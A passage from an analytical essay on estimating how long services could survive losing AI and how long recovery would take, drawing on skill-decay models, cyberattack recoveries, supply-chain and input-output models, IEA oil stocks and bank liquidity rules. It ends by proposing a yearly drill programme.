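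The paper's simulation followed 100 people over 200 time steps, with the AI able to do 70 per cent of tasks. People kept at least 0.80 of full capability when K was below 0.80. They kept 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90, and almost none at K = 0.95. The paper calls this the enrichment paradox and places the threshold at about K = 0.85 because capability falls most steeply there.

That threshold comes from the model, and nobody has observed it in the world. Park and colleagues call it "a model-derived hypothesis". It moves between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they change the settings, and without random variation, full skill can persist in the model until K reaches 1. They set the forgetting rate for each of four fields from a single measured decline, including the disputed decline in colonoscopy, and a model with one adjustable rate can match any single number. They also fitted the model to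 school mathematics scores in 15 countries. The fit was close, but it is weak evidence about AI because they used internet adoption as the measure of delegation, and they accept that it does not prove causation.

The most alarming claim concerns recovery. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI. They estimate about 2,000 time units to get from no capability to half, with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. Their own equation gives a much smaller number. With no delegation, the time is

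ln[(0.5 + ε) / (0.5ε)] / [α(1 + ε)] = ln(102) / 0.0505 ≈ 92 time units

Elsewhere they report 77.8 units, which fits the equation if people start with 1 per cent of full capability. The figure of 2,000 equals 1/(αε), which does not account for the fact that people learn faster as their skill returns. If a time unit is a month, 92 units is under eight years rather than centuries, though that would still be a disaster for a hospital.

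In this equation, as in the training calculation, recovery time depends heavily on the starting point. People who still have 0.3 of full capability get back to half in about 17 time units instead of 92. Regular practice could preserve about that much capability. With K at 0.90, one day a week without AI raises simulated capability from 0.16 to 0.31. The paper reports this as a 92 per cent gain, but people still have less than a third of full capability.

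### Returns to paper after cyberattacks

No large organization is known to have switched back to human workers at short notice for tasks that AI had done for years. Cyberattacks are the closest precedent, because they have forced hospitals and companies to work without their computers for weeks.

On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted much of the computer network of Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive, which shut down its remaining systems to contain the attack. Staff went back to pen and paper, and hospitals cancelled many appointments. The attackers released a decryption key on 20 May, but a review published that December by the consultancy PwC found that the health service took until 21 September, 130 days after the attack, to decrypt all its servers. By then it had restored 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. PwC judged that recovery would probably have taken considerably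 longer without the key.

In 2023 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, advised them to prepare for at least four weeks without critical technology. Four weeks of preparations would have run out long before the last Irish systems returned, although the most urgent ones came back sooner.

Recovery can also be faster than expected. The NotPetya attack of June 2017 destroyed most of the shipping company Maersk's computer systems. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, a job he would have expected to take six months. He said people handled about 80 per cent of the usual volume by hand in the meantime. Maersk was lucky that a power cut in Ghana had kept one essential server offline, so its data survived.

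Returning to manual work would probably be harder after a long reliance on AI than it was in these cases. Irish nurses and Maersk's port staff had lost their records and tools, but they still knew how to do their jobs. However, an office that loses only its AI keeps its email, files and telephones, which the Irish hospitals often did not have.

### Correcting for optimistic estimates

Ford's suppliers understated their recovery times, and an office manager has similar reasons to promise a quick recovery. The simplest correction is to compare earlier plans with what happened. If the claims office has run five training programmes, for example, it can compare how long each was planned to take with how long it took.

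| Planned | Actual | Actual / planned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 12 days | 1.2 |
| 10 days | 13 days | 1.3 |
| 20 days | 24 days | 1.2 |
| 20 days | 40 days | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 45 days | 1.5 |

The middle ratio is 1.3, so the planned 14 days become about 18, and the margin shrinks from six days to two. With the worst ratio, training takes 28 days and the margin is −8 days. The office should report both results. Five cases are too few to treat the worst as a limit, and programmes run in quiet years may understate the delays in a crisis. If the manager's estimate already includes a safety allowance, the analyst should remove it before multiplying by the ratio, to avoid correcting for delays twice.

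When steps run in parallel, a plan can be too optimistic even if the estimate for every step is right on average. Suppose the contract and the technical connection are each equally likely to take 6 or 10 days, independently of each other. Each takes 8 days on average, so a planner might allow 8 days for both. But testing can't start until both are done, which takes 10 days in three cases out of four, or 9 days on average. A third such step raises the average to 9½ days.

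Timing a rehearsal gives a better estimate than correcting a guess. The radiology department can put a second supplier's contract through its approval process and test that supplier's system on old scans without changing anything for patients. Timing both steps would replace 15 of the 21 assumed days with measured ones. Once the contract is in place, the hospital also no longer has to wait for it in an emergency.

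## Combining sectors that depend on each other

An estimate of how long a single service can last without AI assumes that everything around it keeps working. The radiology department, for example, can last four days only if the hospital still has electricity. That assumption is reasonable when one hospital loses one AI product, but when a whole country loses its AI, the power company, the banks and the hauliers may all be disrupted in the same week.

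Averaging the sectors' margins hides the problem. If nine services have margins of +10 days and electricity has −5, the average is +8.5 days, yet all nine may stop soon after the electricity does. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, makes a similar point about probabilities. If a system needs every one of its n parts, and part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the system fails with probability

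1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − Fₙ)

With ten parts that each have a 5 per cent chance of failing, the system has a 40 per cent chance.

The formula leaves out time, though. Manheim gives the example of a dairy farm that manages its supplies with software on remote servers and, without them, might eventually be unable to feed its cows. That won't happen in the first hour if there is feed in the barn. A combined estimate therefore has to include how long each service can keep running without each of the others.

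### Working forward from the day of the loss

A sector stops when its own time to survive ends, or earlier if an input it needs has been missing for too long. Its recovery may also have to wait for another sector's. An analyst can combine the estimates in five steps:

1. Estimate each sector's two times as if all the other sectors were working.
2. List the inputs each sector needs from the others, and how long it can run without each one.
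3. List what each sector's recovery requires, which may differ from what its daily work requires.
4. Find the sector that stops first, see which sectors it brings down and when, and continue in order of date. If an input returns before a sector has run out of time, it does not stop that sector.
5. Give a recovery date to the sectors whose recovery needs nothing from the others, then to those that need only sectors with a date, and so on.

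The fourth and fifth steps have to go together, because the analyst needs to know whether an input will be back in time. For each sector, the arithmetic is:

stopping day = the earlier of its own time to survive and (the day an input fails + the time it can run without that input)

recovery day = the day its last requirement returns + its own time to recover

Suppose payments and food distribution both lose their AI on day 0 (all figures are invented). Payments fail on day 2 and return to normal on day 5, a margin of −3 days. On its own, distribution could operate for 10 days without AI and recover in 4, a margin of +6 days. The average margin is +1.5 days, which looks tolerable.

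But the distributor pays its suppliers on delivery and can run for only one day without payments. It also has to buy a replacement system, and the banks hold back large business payments until they are back to normal. Distribution therefore stops on day 3, starts recovering on day 5 and finishes on day 9. Its margin is 3 − 9 = −6 days.

| Change | Distribution can last until | Distribution recovers on | Margin |
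|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 3 | Day 9 | −6 days |
| It can buy the new system on credit | Day 3 | Day 5 | −2 days |
| It can run two days without payments | Day 4 | Day 9 | −5 days |
| It can run four days without payments | Day 10 | Day 9 | +1 day |
| Payments return on day 2½ | Day 10 | Day 6½ | +3½ days |

With credit, the new system is ready on day 4, but the distributor still can't pay for food until day 5. A sector recovers only when its own repairs are finished and the inputs for its daily work are available again.

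If the distributor can run for two days without payments instead of one, its margin grows by one day. If it can run for four days, the margin grows by seven, because payments return before it runs out of time. Near such a threshold, a small error in one estimate can completely change the answer. The last row shows that the best way to protect a sector may be to invest in another one. Restoring payments two and a half days sooner improves distribution's margin by nine and a half days, which the distributor's managers could not have discovered by studying distribution alone.

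The ten-day estimate may be too optimistic once payments have stopped, because the people who plan delivery routes by hand might also have to collect cash. If the fallbacks for two losses rely on the same staff, the analyst needs to estimate the capacity of both fallbacks together.

The analyst also has to use short enough time steps. Weekly checks of the two sectors would show payments working on day 0 and day 7, but miss the failure in between that stopped distribution. Dubaniowski and Heinimann (2021), in *Time granularity impact on propagation of disruptions in a system-of-systems simulation*, damaged a simulated water network and measured the effect on businesses, with a power network linked to both. Recovery time greatly affected how far the damage spread. They recommend exchanging data between the simulated networks at intervals of less than 1.13 times the expected recovery time. That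 figure comes from three artificial networks, but longer intervals can hide brief failures in other simulations too.

### Recoveries that wait for each other

Now suppose the payments companies need new servers, but the distributor has reserved its lorries for food and medicine until its own system is back. Payments recover five days after distribution does, and distribution recovers four days after payments do. Payments would therefore have to recover nine days after they recover, which is impossible, so the fifth step of the procedure never gives either sector a date. The payments companies and the distributor could still each report, truthfully, that they need less than a week once the other is working.

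This is the closest the arithmetic comes to Christiano's society that cannot recover. In practice, someone outside the loop can usually break it. If the government guarantees the distributor's bills on day 6, distribution recovers on day 10 and payments on day 15. If the guarantee had been ready on day 0, distribution would have recovered on day 4 without stopping, and payments would have returned on day 9.

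Restarting a power grid after a total blackout poses the same problem. Most large power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, so they and the grid would each need the other to restart first. Grid operators therefore arrange for some stations, such as hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own diesel generators, to be able to start without the grid, which engineers call a black start. Those stations power a line to the next station, and the operators reconnect customers gradually so that demand does not exceed supply.

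Grid engineers know in advance what each station needs, but a payments company may learn only during the crisis that its servers depend on the distributor's new system. An estimate should list, for every loop in the recovery requirements, the resource that would break the loop, who controls that resource and when it was last tested. The resource must not depend on whatever has failed. For example, if a grid operator came to rely on an AI in a distant data centre to plan its black start, and the data centre had no power, the operator would need the AI to restore power and the AI would need power to run.

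### What economic models with inventories add

Economists who study natural disasters have built models in which shortages spread from one industry to another and stocks delay them. *Modeling the Role of Inventories and Heterogeneity* (Hallegatte, 2014) groups supplies by how soon a shortage causes harm. A shortage of electricity or water, which firms cannot store, can halt the whole economy. Shortages of steel and chemicals cause trouble only in the medium term because firms can store them for a while. Inessential supplies matter only in the long run and are easy to replace with imports. When the model is applied to Louisiana after Hurricane Katrina, the simulated losses from bottlenecks are large in the first year, and losses are smaller during the rest of the reconstruction.

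AI could be like electricity, which is hard to store, or like steel, which can be stockpiled, depending on how people use it. A claims office can't store answers about cases it hasn't received yet. The finished programs that AI had helped the Ethereum traders write, however, were a kind of inventory.

Barker and Santos (2010), in *Measuring the efficacy of inventory with a dynamic input-output model*, put a number on what a stock is worth to the sectors around it. Their model tracks each sector's inoperability, the share of its planned output that it fails to deliver:

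q(t + 1) = q(t) + K[A\*q(t) + c\*(t) − q(t)]

Here q(t) lists the inoperability of every sector on day t, A\* describes how strongly each sector's failure affects the others, c\* is the loss of demand from final customers, and K sets how fast the sectors recover. A sector with a damaged factory delivers from its stock first, so the damage does not spread until the stock runs out.

In their first example, one sector produces goods worth $1 million a day and another $2 million. The second loses 15 per cent of its production. With K = 0.2 and a link of 0.5 between the two, the first sector's production falls short by 1.5 per cent (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.15) the next day, although nothing in it has broken. Over 30 days the two sectors lose $2.15 million. If the second sector has $400,000 of stock, they lose $1.64 million. The stock reduces the loss by about $515,000, which is more than its own value,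 because repairs continue while it lasts.

The model is of limited use for AI because of the direction in which it passes losses between sectors. The 0.5 is the share of the first sector's output that the second one buys, so the first sector suffers because it has lost a customer. The distributor, by contrast, had lost something it needed. Applied to an AI failure, the equation would count lost sales at the companies that supply chips and electricity to AI firms, but miss most of the harm to hospitals. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025), which applies the simpler equation without stocks to power cuts, describes the results as upstream losses, meaning losses among suppliers. Barker and Santos also acknowledge that a stock of finished goods does not suit many essential services, and suggest counting substitutes such as backup generators, whose equivalent for AI would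 be fallback capacity.

The COVID-19 lockdown provided a rare test of a model that does track missing inputs. In *In and out of lockdown* (2021), Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues revised the study in which analysts had rated each industry's inputs as critical or not. Their model simulates the economy day by day. Each industry holds a stock of inputs, measured in days, and its production is limited when a critical input runs short. In May 2020 they predicted that British output in the second quarter would be 21.5 per cent below its level at the end of 2019, and the official estimate was 22.1 per cent.

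The predictions for single industries were much worse, with an average error of about 14 percentage points, or 12 in the revised version. An error of that size could easily turn a positive margin into a negative one. The list of inputs in the second step of the procedure should be short, because the simulated economy almost completely collapsed when the researchers treated every input as critical and the shocks were severe.

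Shortages also take time to spread. The earlier version, *Production networks and epidemic spreading*, estimates that a shock can take days to weeks to pass through several layers of a large network. A sector that uses no AI itself may therefore look safe in the first week and stop operating in the third.

A whole network can be close to collapse without any one firm noticing. *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (Martin, Moran and colleagues, 2026) simulates firms that need perishable inputs, cannot substitute others for them, and suffer separate random setbacks. Above a critical level of stock, the simulated economy absorbs the setbacks. Below it, large economies almost surely collapse eventually, even though no shock hits all the firms at once. Total output becomes more volatile as stocks fall towards the critical level. Stock is expensive, so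 competing firms have a reason to keep cutting it, and none of them knows where the critical level is.

Employers have a similar reason to cut the staff who could do an AI's work. The model is too simple to determine how many each should keep, but it suggests that decisions that are sensible for each firm can together make the economy fragile. In the model, the danger disappears if firms have enough alternative suppliers and can switch before the shortage has spread. With AI, switching would require another system that still works.

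### Faster recovery compared with more backups

In *Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Reliability and Effects on Drug Shortages*, Tucker and Daskin (2022) model a generic cancer drug that needs one supplier of the active ingredient, one factory and one production line. Using American shortage records, they estimate that the supplier works for 17.3 years on average and is then down for 1.2 years, so it is available 93.5 per cent of the time. The factory is available 97.2 per cent of the time and the line 99.1 per cent. Patients can get the drug only when all three work, which is about 90 per cent of the time (0.935 × 0.972 × 0.991).

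| Supply chain | Time in shortage | Average time between shortages | Average length of a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean (no backups) | 10% | 4.7 years | 0.5 years |
| Lean, with recovery twice as fast | 5% | 4.7 years | 0.3 years |
| With a backup production line | 9% | 10.5 years | 1.0 years |
| With a backup supplier | 4% | 6.2 years | 0.3 years |

Doubling the recovery rate halves the expected shortage. Adding a backup supplier is the only single change that reduces it more, because the main supplier is unavailable more often than the factory or the line.

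The backup line makes the average shortage longer because it prevents most of the short ones. A fault on a single line lasts about a month, and with a second line such faults rarely cause shortages. Nearly all the remaining shortages come from failures of suppliers and factories, which take longer to fix. A sector's average recovery time can therefore get worse even though the sector has become safer, so analysts should also look at the number of failures.

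Tucker and Daskin assume that nobody holds a safety stock, so every stoppage immediately causes a shortage. When a service has some time to survive, faster recovery can help even more. For example, with 20 days of stock, a 30-day stoppage leaves patients without the drug for 10 days, but halving the stoppage to 15 days prevents the shortage.

They also assume that suppliers fail independently. If both suppliers bought from the same chemical plant and always failed together, the drug would be short 10 per cent of the time, the same as with one supplier.

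### Backups that rest on the same thing

A shared failure occurs when several components fail at once because they depend on the same thing. Suppose a bank uses two AI providers, each down 1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, the bank is without both for 0.01 per cent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But both may run in one data centre without the bank's contracts showing it. If they go down only when the data centre does, the bank is without AI for about 88 hours a year.

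In *Structural Measures of Resilience for Supply Chains*, Papachristou, Rahimian and Azadegan define a supply network's resilience as the highest rate of supplier failure at which it still makes nearly all its products with high probability. In their model, a product is available only if all its inputs are available and at least one of its own suppliers is working. They simulated three small industrial networks with ten suppliers for every product. Resilience fell steadily as the suppliers' failures became more correlated, and when suppliers nearly always failed together, having ten was hardly better than having one.

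Papachristou and colleagues also argue that adding inputs can make a network weaker, because each new kind of part a firm needs is one more that can go missing. Buying the same part from a second maker does give the firm a backup. They call networks with very many raw materials "top hats" and show mathematically that they become fragile as they grow. "Rolling pins", which have few raw materials, few finished goods and few links per product, can absorb larger shocks. Their evidence from real supply chains is weaker than the theory. Among networks of the same size, having ten times as many raw materials was associated with only about 6 per cent less resilience.

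The combination procedure can handle a shared data centre, login service, network or underlying model if the analyst lists it as a separate sector and records that both AI providers depend on it. It is hard to find out what is shared. Cursor's users could see that the tool offered several companies' models, but they could not tell whether those models would fail on the same September morning.

Recovery plans can also share a weak point, and it is easy to miss that they may rely on the same people. Suppose ten hospitals like the one in the radiology example all lose their AI. Each plans to close the gap by hiring temporary radiologists who can read 150 scans a day. But all ten plan to use the same agency, whose staff can read 600 scans a day in total, and the plans together require 1,500. If the agency divides its staff equally, each hospital's backlog grows by 90 scans a day and reaches the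 limit of 600 in under seven days. If it sends everyone to four hospitals, those four can continue indefinitely, while the other six reach the limit in four days.

Each hospital's plan is sound if no other hospital needs the same resource at the same time. An analyst can detect conflicts by adding up what all the plans would take from a shared resource and comparing the total with the supply. If the total is larger, the sector estimate needs an assumption about who gets served first.

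That assumption can matter as much as the size of the shortage. Pichler, Hurt and colleagues (2024), in *Economic impacts of a drastic gas supply shock and short-term mitigation strategies*, examined what would have happened to Austria if Russian gas, about 80 per cent of its supply, had stopped on 1 June 2022. They assumed that the European Union would find the same amount of replacement gas whether or not its members cooperated.

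| | Countries share gas by agreement | Each country buys for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gas lost by Austrian industry | 10% | 53% |
| Direct loss of output | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Loss including effects on other industries | 1.7% | 8.4% |

The sudden stop did not happen, so these figures remain untested. Austria's advantage under the agreement would also have come partly from gas that other countries could have used. If an Austrian estimate assumed cooperation and a German estimate for the same winter assumed none, at least one would be wrong, even if each looked reasonable.

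## Tracking the margin over time

A single estimate shows whether the claims office could cope with losing its AI this year. Repeating the estimate every year also shows whether the office is becoming less able to cope, which its ordinary reports may not reveal.

### The claims office at two dates

Suppose the office has 80 people when it makes its first estimate and does not replace the ten who leave each year (all figures are invented). The AI keeps improving, so the remaining staff still settle all 1,000 cases a day. After five years, 30 people remain. Claimants wait no longer than before, and daily output per person has risen from 12.5 cases to about 33, so the office appears to be doing very well.

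Without the AI, each person could still settle only 10 cases a day. The table combines the backlog formula with the earlier training calculation, in which the number of competent staff can double every 14 days.

| Year | Staff | Daily output with AI | Time to survive | Time to recover | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 1,000 cases | 20 days | 14 days | +6 days |
| 1 | 70 | 1,000 cases | 13.3 days | 14 days | −0.7 days |
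| 2 | 60 | 1,000 cases | 10 days | 14 days | −4 days |
| 3 | 50 | 1,000 cases | 8 days | 14 days | −6 days |
| 4 | 40 | 1,000 cases | 6.7 days | 28 days | −21.3 days |
| 5 | 30 | 1,000 cases | 5.7 days | 28 days | −22.3 days |

The margin shrinks by about 28 days, half because survival time gets shorter and half because recovery takes longer. It turns negative in the first year, when the 72nd employee leaves.

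The first departures shorten survival the most. The office loses almost seven days of survival time when it goes from 80 people to 70, but only one when it goes from 40 to 30. This is because the first ten departures raise the daily shortfall by half, from 200 cases to 300, while the last ten raise it by a sixth, from 600 to 700. The effect is stronger in an office that starts with 100 people. It never falls behind at full staff, but it lasts 80 days with 95 people and 40 days with 90. An office that starts measuring only when its survival time looks short has therefore already lost most of that time.

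This also makes the margin hard to extrapolate. The margin is +26 days with 90 people and +6 with 80, so a straight line predicts −14 days at the next estimate, with 70 people. The correct figure is −0.7 days. Forecasters should project the number of staff and their unaided speed, then recalculate the margin from those.

### Summarizing many services

The office can report its result as a difference, the time to survive minus the time to recover, or as a ratio, the first divided by the second. In year 0 the difference is +6 days and the ratio is 1.43. By year 5 the ratio has fallen to 0.20.

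Managers can use the difference to see how long the service would stay below its minimum level, and the ratio to see how far recovery could overrun its estimate before the service fails. A ratio of 1.43 allows an overrun of 43 per cent. The ratio also makes fast and slow services easier to compare. A payment system that lasts two hours and recovers in one has a margin of an hour, and its recovery could take twice as long as planned. If a benefits office lasts 61 days and recovers in 60, its margin is a day, but a 2 per cent delay would use it up. The ratio is less informative when recovery takes almost no time, because it becomes very large.

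Neither figure shows how deep the failure would be, so the daily shortfall should still be reported as well. Even the total harm can be the same for disruptions with different peaks. *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS* (Vogel and Langendörfer, 2026) models a disruption in which risk jumps to a peak r₀ and then decays at a rate λ, so the cumulative harm is r₀/λ. A peak of 2 that decays at 0.1 a day and a peak of 8 that decays at 0.4 a day both add up to 20, but only the second may reach a level that kills patients. The paper illustrates its model with a simplified energy system and has no field data.

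A government that follows many services will want a summary, but an average is a poor choice because improvement in some services can hide decline in others. In this invented example, the pension and tax offices have bought second AI systems, while the other three services have lost staff.

| Service | Margin in year 0 | Margin in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | +1 day | −2 days |
| Scan reports | +3 days | −5 days |
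| Insurance claims | +6 days | −6 days |
| Pension payments | +10 days | +43 days |
| Tax refunds | +20 days | +90 days |
| **Average** | +8 days | +24 days |
| **Share with a negative margin** | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| **Worst margin** | +1 day | −6 days |

The average margin triples even though most of the services can no longer last through an outage. The share of services with a negative margin shows the deterioration, but a gap of an hour counts the same as a gap of a year, and officials could improve the share by splitting one healthy service into three. The worst margin has neither problem, though a single bad estimate can determine it. It makes sense to publish both figures, calculated after allowing for the links between sectors, and to name the services with negative margins.

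Another way to report the worst case is to find the smallest change that would cause a failure. *Reverse stress testing for supply chains* (2026) does this with an optimization model, which can also show that every scenario within a certain distance of normal conditions is safe. For the claims office in year 0, the margin turns negative if nine people leave, if everyone works 11 per cent more slowly than expected, or if demand rises by 9 per cent. Smaller changes can also cause a failure when combined. If unaided capacity is 5 per cent lower and demand 5 per cent higher, the office lasts 13.8 days, a few hours short of the time it needs to recover. Managers may find these thresholds easier to judge than a margin of six days.

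### When both times are uncertain

So far these figures treat both times as known. Suppose instead that the office lasts either 15 or 20 days, with equal probability, depending on whether its staff tire. Training takes 12 or 18 days, also with equal probability. The average margin is 17.5 − 15 = +2.5 days, but the relevant quantity is

probability of failure = P(time to recover > time to survive)

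The office fails only if it lasts 15 days and training takes 18. If the two times are unrelated, it fails in one case out of four. But an epidemic could both exhaust the staff and delay the training. If the two bad outcomes always coincide, the office fails in half the cases, even though its average margin is still +2.5 days. Both probabilities assume that the office has lost its AI, so calculating them doesn't require an estimate of how likely that loss is.

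The office could use its own records instead of the invented training times. Its five past programmes took between 1.2 and 2 times as long as planned, so training planned for 14 days could take about 17, 17, 18, 21 or 28. An office that lasts 20 days would fail in two of these five cases, and one that lasts only 15 days because its staff tire would fail in all five. If there is an even chance that the staff tire, the probability of failure is 70 per cent. Five programmes are a small sample, but they show that the planned margin of +6 days is a poor guide on its own.

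Measurement error also affects what counts as a trend. If a drill measures unaided speed to within 5 per cent, the office with 80 people could last between 17 and 25 days, and the office with 30 between 5.6 and 5.8 days. The estimate is least precise while the service is still fairly safe, so a drop of two or three days then may be due to chance. Larger drills would narrow the range.

### Ninety days of oil

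For decades, oil-importing countries have measured their time to survive without imports. The International Energy Agency (IEA), founded in 1974 after an oil crisis, requires its members to hold emergency reserves equal to at least 90 days of net oil imports. To calculate the number of days, the IEA deducts 10 per cent of a country's reserves for inaccessible oil, such as the layer at the bottom of a tank, then divides the rest by the country's average daily net imports in the previous calendar year.

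The rule turned the vague aim of security of supply into a number that members can calculate every month and compare. The number measures how long a country could replace all its imports from stock, but does not estimate how long a disruption would last. IEA (2025) presents the figure alongside other indicators, including import dependency and reliance on Russian oil.

The war in Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, showed how easily people can misread such a number. The fighting disrupted about a fifth of the world's oil and gas supply, and IEA members agreed to release a record 400 million barrels. According to Newsmax's *IEA* (2026), 72 per cent of the planned release was crude oil. But diesel was the fuel in shortest supply. By October its price had reached record highs in many countries, and IEA members agreed to give it priority, as Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release,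 says 100m barrels still to come* (2026) reports. They still held about 1.1 billion barrels in public stocks, of which a little over 200 million were diesel. A count of "staff who can work without AI" could mislead in the same way if it included many clerks but no radiologists.

The size of a stock also doesn't show how fast people can use it. Rigzone's *IEA Expects Quick Release of Asia Pacific Oil Stocks* notes that the United States expected to take about 120 days to deliver its 172 million barrels. In November, Al Bayan's *وكالة الطاقة الدولية* reported that IEA members had withdrawn 349 million barrels in total, with further releases planned until late February 2027. A list of retired claims handlers who could work during an AI outage has the same limitation. If the office can bring back only two a week, it can't count them all as fallback capacity on the first day.

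National totals can also hide local shortages. On 19 March, 80 of the roughly 3,000 petrol stations in New South Wales had no diesel, mainly because of panic buying, although Australia had about 30 days' supply (The Straits Times, *Australia calls for calm as Middle East war fans anxiety*). The article treats Australia's 30 days of diesel and 36 days of petrol as evidence that it had broken the IEA's 90-day rule, but the rule counts days of net imports of all oil. The Australian government's updates count days of consumption, which Xinhua's *Australia's diesel stocks rise to 34 days amid global supply disruptions* (2026) gives separately for each fuel. Australia had still been below the IEA's minimum for years. At the end of 2014, it had 52 days of net imports, while IEA members overall had more than 220, according to Knoema's *Crude Oil Price Forecast*.

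Countries can also meet the rule without storing 90 days of oil at home for emergencies. They may count companies' commercial stocks, oil held abroad and "tickets", which are paid options to buy someone else's oil in a crisis. A ticket can protect a country well if the seller delivers. Net exporters have no minimum, and *How long would countries' oil stocks last?* (Gaudiaut, 2026) notes that they now include the United States. A company that sells a ticket may not count the same oil towards its own obligation, a safeguard worth copying. Hospitals that rely on the same agency for temporary radiologists need a similar rule, so that no two of them count the same person.

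Last year's figures are also a poor basis for measuring anything that grows quickly. If a country has 9,000 barrels in stock and imported 100 a day last year, it officially has 90 days of supply. If it now imports 150 a day, the stock will last only 60. An index of dependence on AI should therefore use current demand.

### Thirty days of cash

Banks have a requirement that comes closer to comparing two times. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, introduced the liquidity coverage ratio to ensure that a bank can survive 30 days of severe withdrawals:

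liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets / net cash outflows over 30 days

The liquidity coverage ratio must normally be at least 100 per cent. The Basel Committee's *LCR20 Calculation* (2019) sets one scenario for all banks, in which depositors withdraw part of their money, other lenders reduce their funding and the bank's credit rating falls by three notches. Banks can be compared because none of them can choose a milder crisis. Suade's *Liquidity Coverage Ratio (LCR)*, a page by a regulatory-software company, describes the ratio's 30-day period as the minimum time managers or supervisors need to take corrective measures. In effect, the rule compares how long a bank could survive with how long it is assumed to need to recover.

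That assumption is the same whether supervisors could rescue the bank in a weekend or would need months. The total can also hide a shortage within the 30 days. Suppose a bank has $100 million in liquid assets, pays out $130 million in the first ten days and receives $40 million in the last ten. Its net outflow is $90 million and its ratio is 111 per cent, yet it runs out of cash before the tenth day. An office that reports only its monthly average of unaided work could miss a bad week in the same way.

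The standard also lets a bank use its liquid assets in a crisis, even if the ratio falls below 100 per cent, so people would be wrong to read the floor as a level that a bank must never go below. It asks supervisors to consider why the ratio fell and whether forcing it back up would spread the trouble to other banks. Similarly, if a hospital's margin turns negative because it has sent staff to help a neighbouring hospital, a fine would discourage it from using the reserve as intended.

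Banks report the ratio at least monthly, must be able to report it daily in a crisis, and have to tell supervisors at once if they expect it to fall below 100 per cent. The ratio comes from a common test, which keeps the results comparable. Banks are also supposed to run their own tests with longer time horizons, which can cover risks that the common test leaves out.

### The proposal to stress-test supply chains

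David Simchi-Levi has proposed a similar system for supply chains, based on the two times. In *Literature review on the stress tests developed and applied* (2025), Ivanov credits David and Edith Simchi-Levi's 2020 article "We Need a Stress Test for Critical Supply Chains" with introducing the term "stress test" to the field. David Simchi-Levi repeated the proposal in INFORMS's *Data science, operations research and analytics play a central role* (2021). He wanted the US government to run tests like those it had required of banks after the financial crisis.

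Researchers have embraced the idea, but practice lags behind. Ivanov reviewed 61 papers for the European Commission's research service and found a gap between research problems and real needs, which he attributes mainly to different methods being used in isolation. A margin requires both time to survive and time to recover, but only time to recover is among the commonly used indicators he lists.

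Gordon, Balthrop and colleagues (2021) warn in *Supply Chain Stress Testing* against making such tests compulsory. Firms that pass may feel safe and stop looking for risks that the test misses. Some critics already wonder whether banks' stress tests are turning into compliance exercises as bankers learn how the tests work. The article adds that firms have good reasons to prepare without being told to. Toyota, for example, reviewed its chip supplies after the 2011 earthquake and fared better than most carmakers in the later chip shortage.

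The objections about false security and learned tests are strong for AI, and they are reasons to prefer unannounced drills to questionnaires. The argument from Toyota is weaker because Toyota learned from a long and costly disruption, while few organizations have lost AI for more than a few hours. A firm also has little reason to pay for the harm that its failure would cause to other sectors.

### A yearly programme

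The programme below adapts these precedents to AI and has not been tested. Its organizers would first choose the essential services, their minimum levels and two or three loss scenarios, and keep them the same from year to year. If they have to change a definition, they should calculate one year's results under both the old and new definitions. Otherwise a more generous backlog limit could look like an improvement in resilience.

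Each year, an outside team would choose a sample of offices and run a drill without AI in each. The claims office's earlier drill, which measured 9.5 cases a day per person, would delay 120 of the week's 5,000 cases, a small enough delay to justify measuring the figure. The team should pick the dates and participants itself and count the offices that refuse, because the best-prepared offices are the most likely to volunteer.

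Between drills, cheaper measures can show whether something has changed.

| Measure | What it helps to estimate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who have done a full day's work without AI in the past year | Time to survive | They may be slower than they were |
| Backlog growth during ordinary outages | Time to survive | Staff may simply wait for the AI to return |
| Free training places and available instructors | Time to recover by returning work to people | Several employers may count the same places |
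| Independent AI providers whose systems the office has tested | Time to recover by switching | The providers may share a model or data centre |

Suppose that six months after the drill, the office's records show that only 74 people have recently worked without AI. At 9.5 cases each, they could settle 703 a day, so the office would last 13.5 days, less than the 14 it needs for training. The office can learn this from its records without waiting for the next drill. The measures should be used in this way to update the estimates of how long the office could last and how long replacing the AI would take. If they were added into a single score, a surplus of training places could hide a lack of instructors.

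Adoption figures can't replace any of these measures. The claims office's adoption rate is 100 per cent in both year 0 and year 5, but its margin falls from +6 to −22 days. Adoption can also rise without making a service more fragile, for instance if an office starts using AI for more cases but keeps its staff in practice and tests a second system. Surveys of AI use are still helpful for deciding which services to examine.

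Sector regulators are probably best placed to collect the results, because they already supervise many of these services and can compare similar firms. AI providers would have to tell them in confidence which data centres, models and suppliers they rely on. A central body would then combine the results from each sector and check whether several recovery plans depend on the same people or equipment.

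Some of the results should be kept from the public, because a list of which hospital would fail first, and how quickly, would help an attacker. But if the results are entirely secret, nobody outside the programme can tell whether they are reported honestly. One compromise is to publish the number of services with negative margins, the trend and the methods. Regulators would see the details, and each firm would see its own results and any conflicts between its plans and those of other firms. Independent auditors should be able to check the underlying data.

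### Auditing the skills that people have kept

An insurer could have its own reason to check whether people can still work without AI. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) describes a client who can't tell from a well-written report whether the firm behind it still has experts who would notice the AI's mistakes. The firm can promise compensation if a mistake gets through. This promise costs a skilled firm less because it expects to pay less often, so making it is a sign of skill. But clients believe the promise only up to the amount that the firm and its insurer could pay.

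Bauer calculates how wide a range of client stakes one such promise can cover while still separating skilled firms from unskilled ones. At best, the width is proportional to

W + (1 + λ)qK

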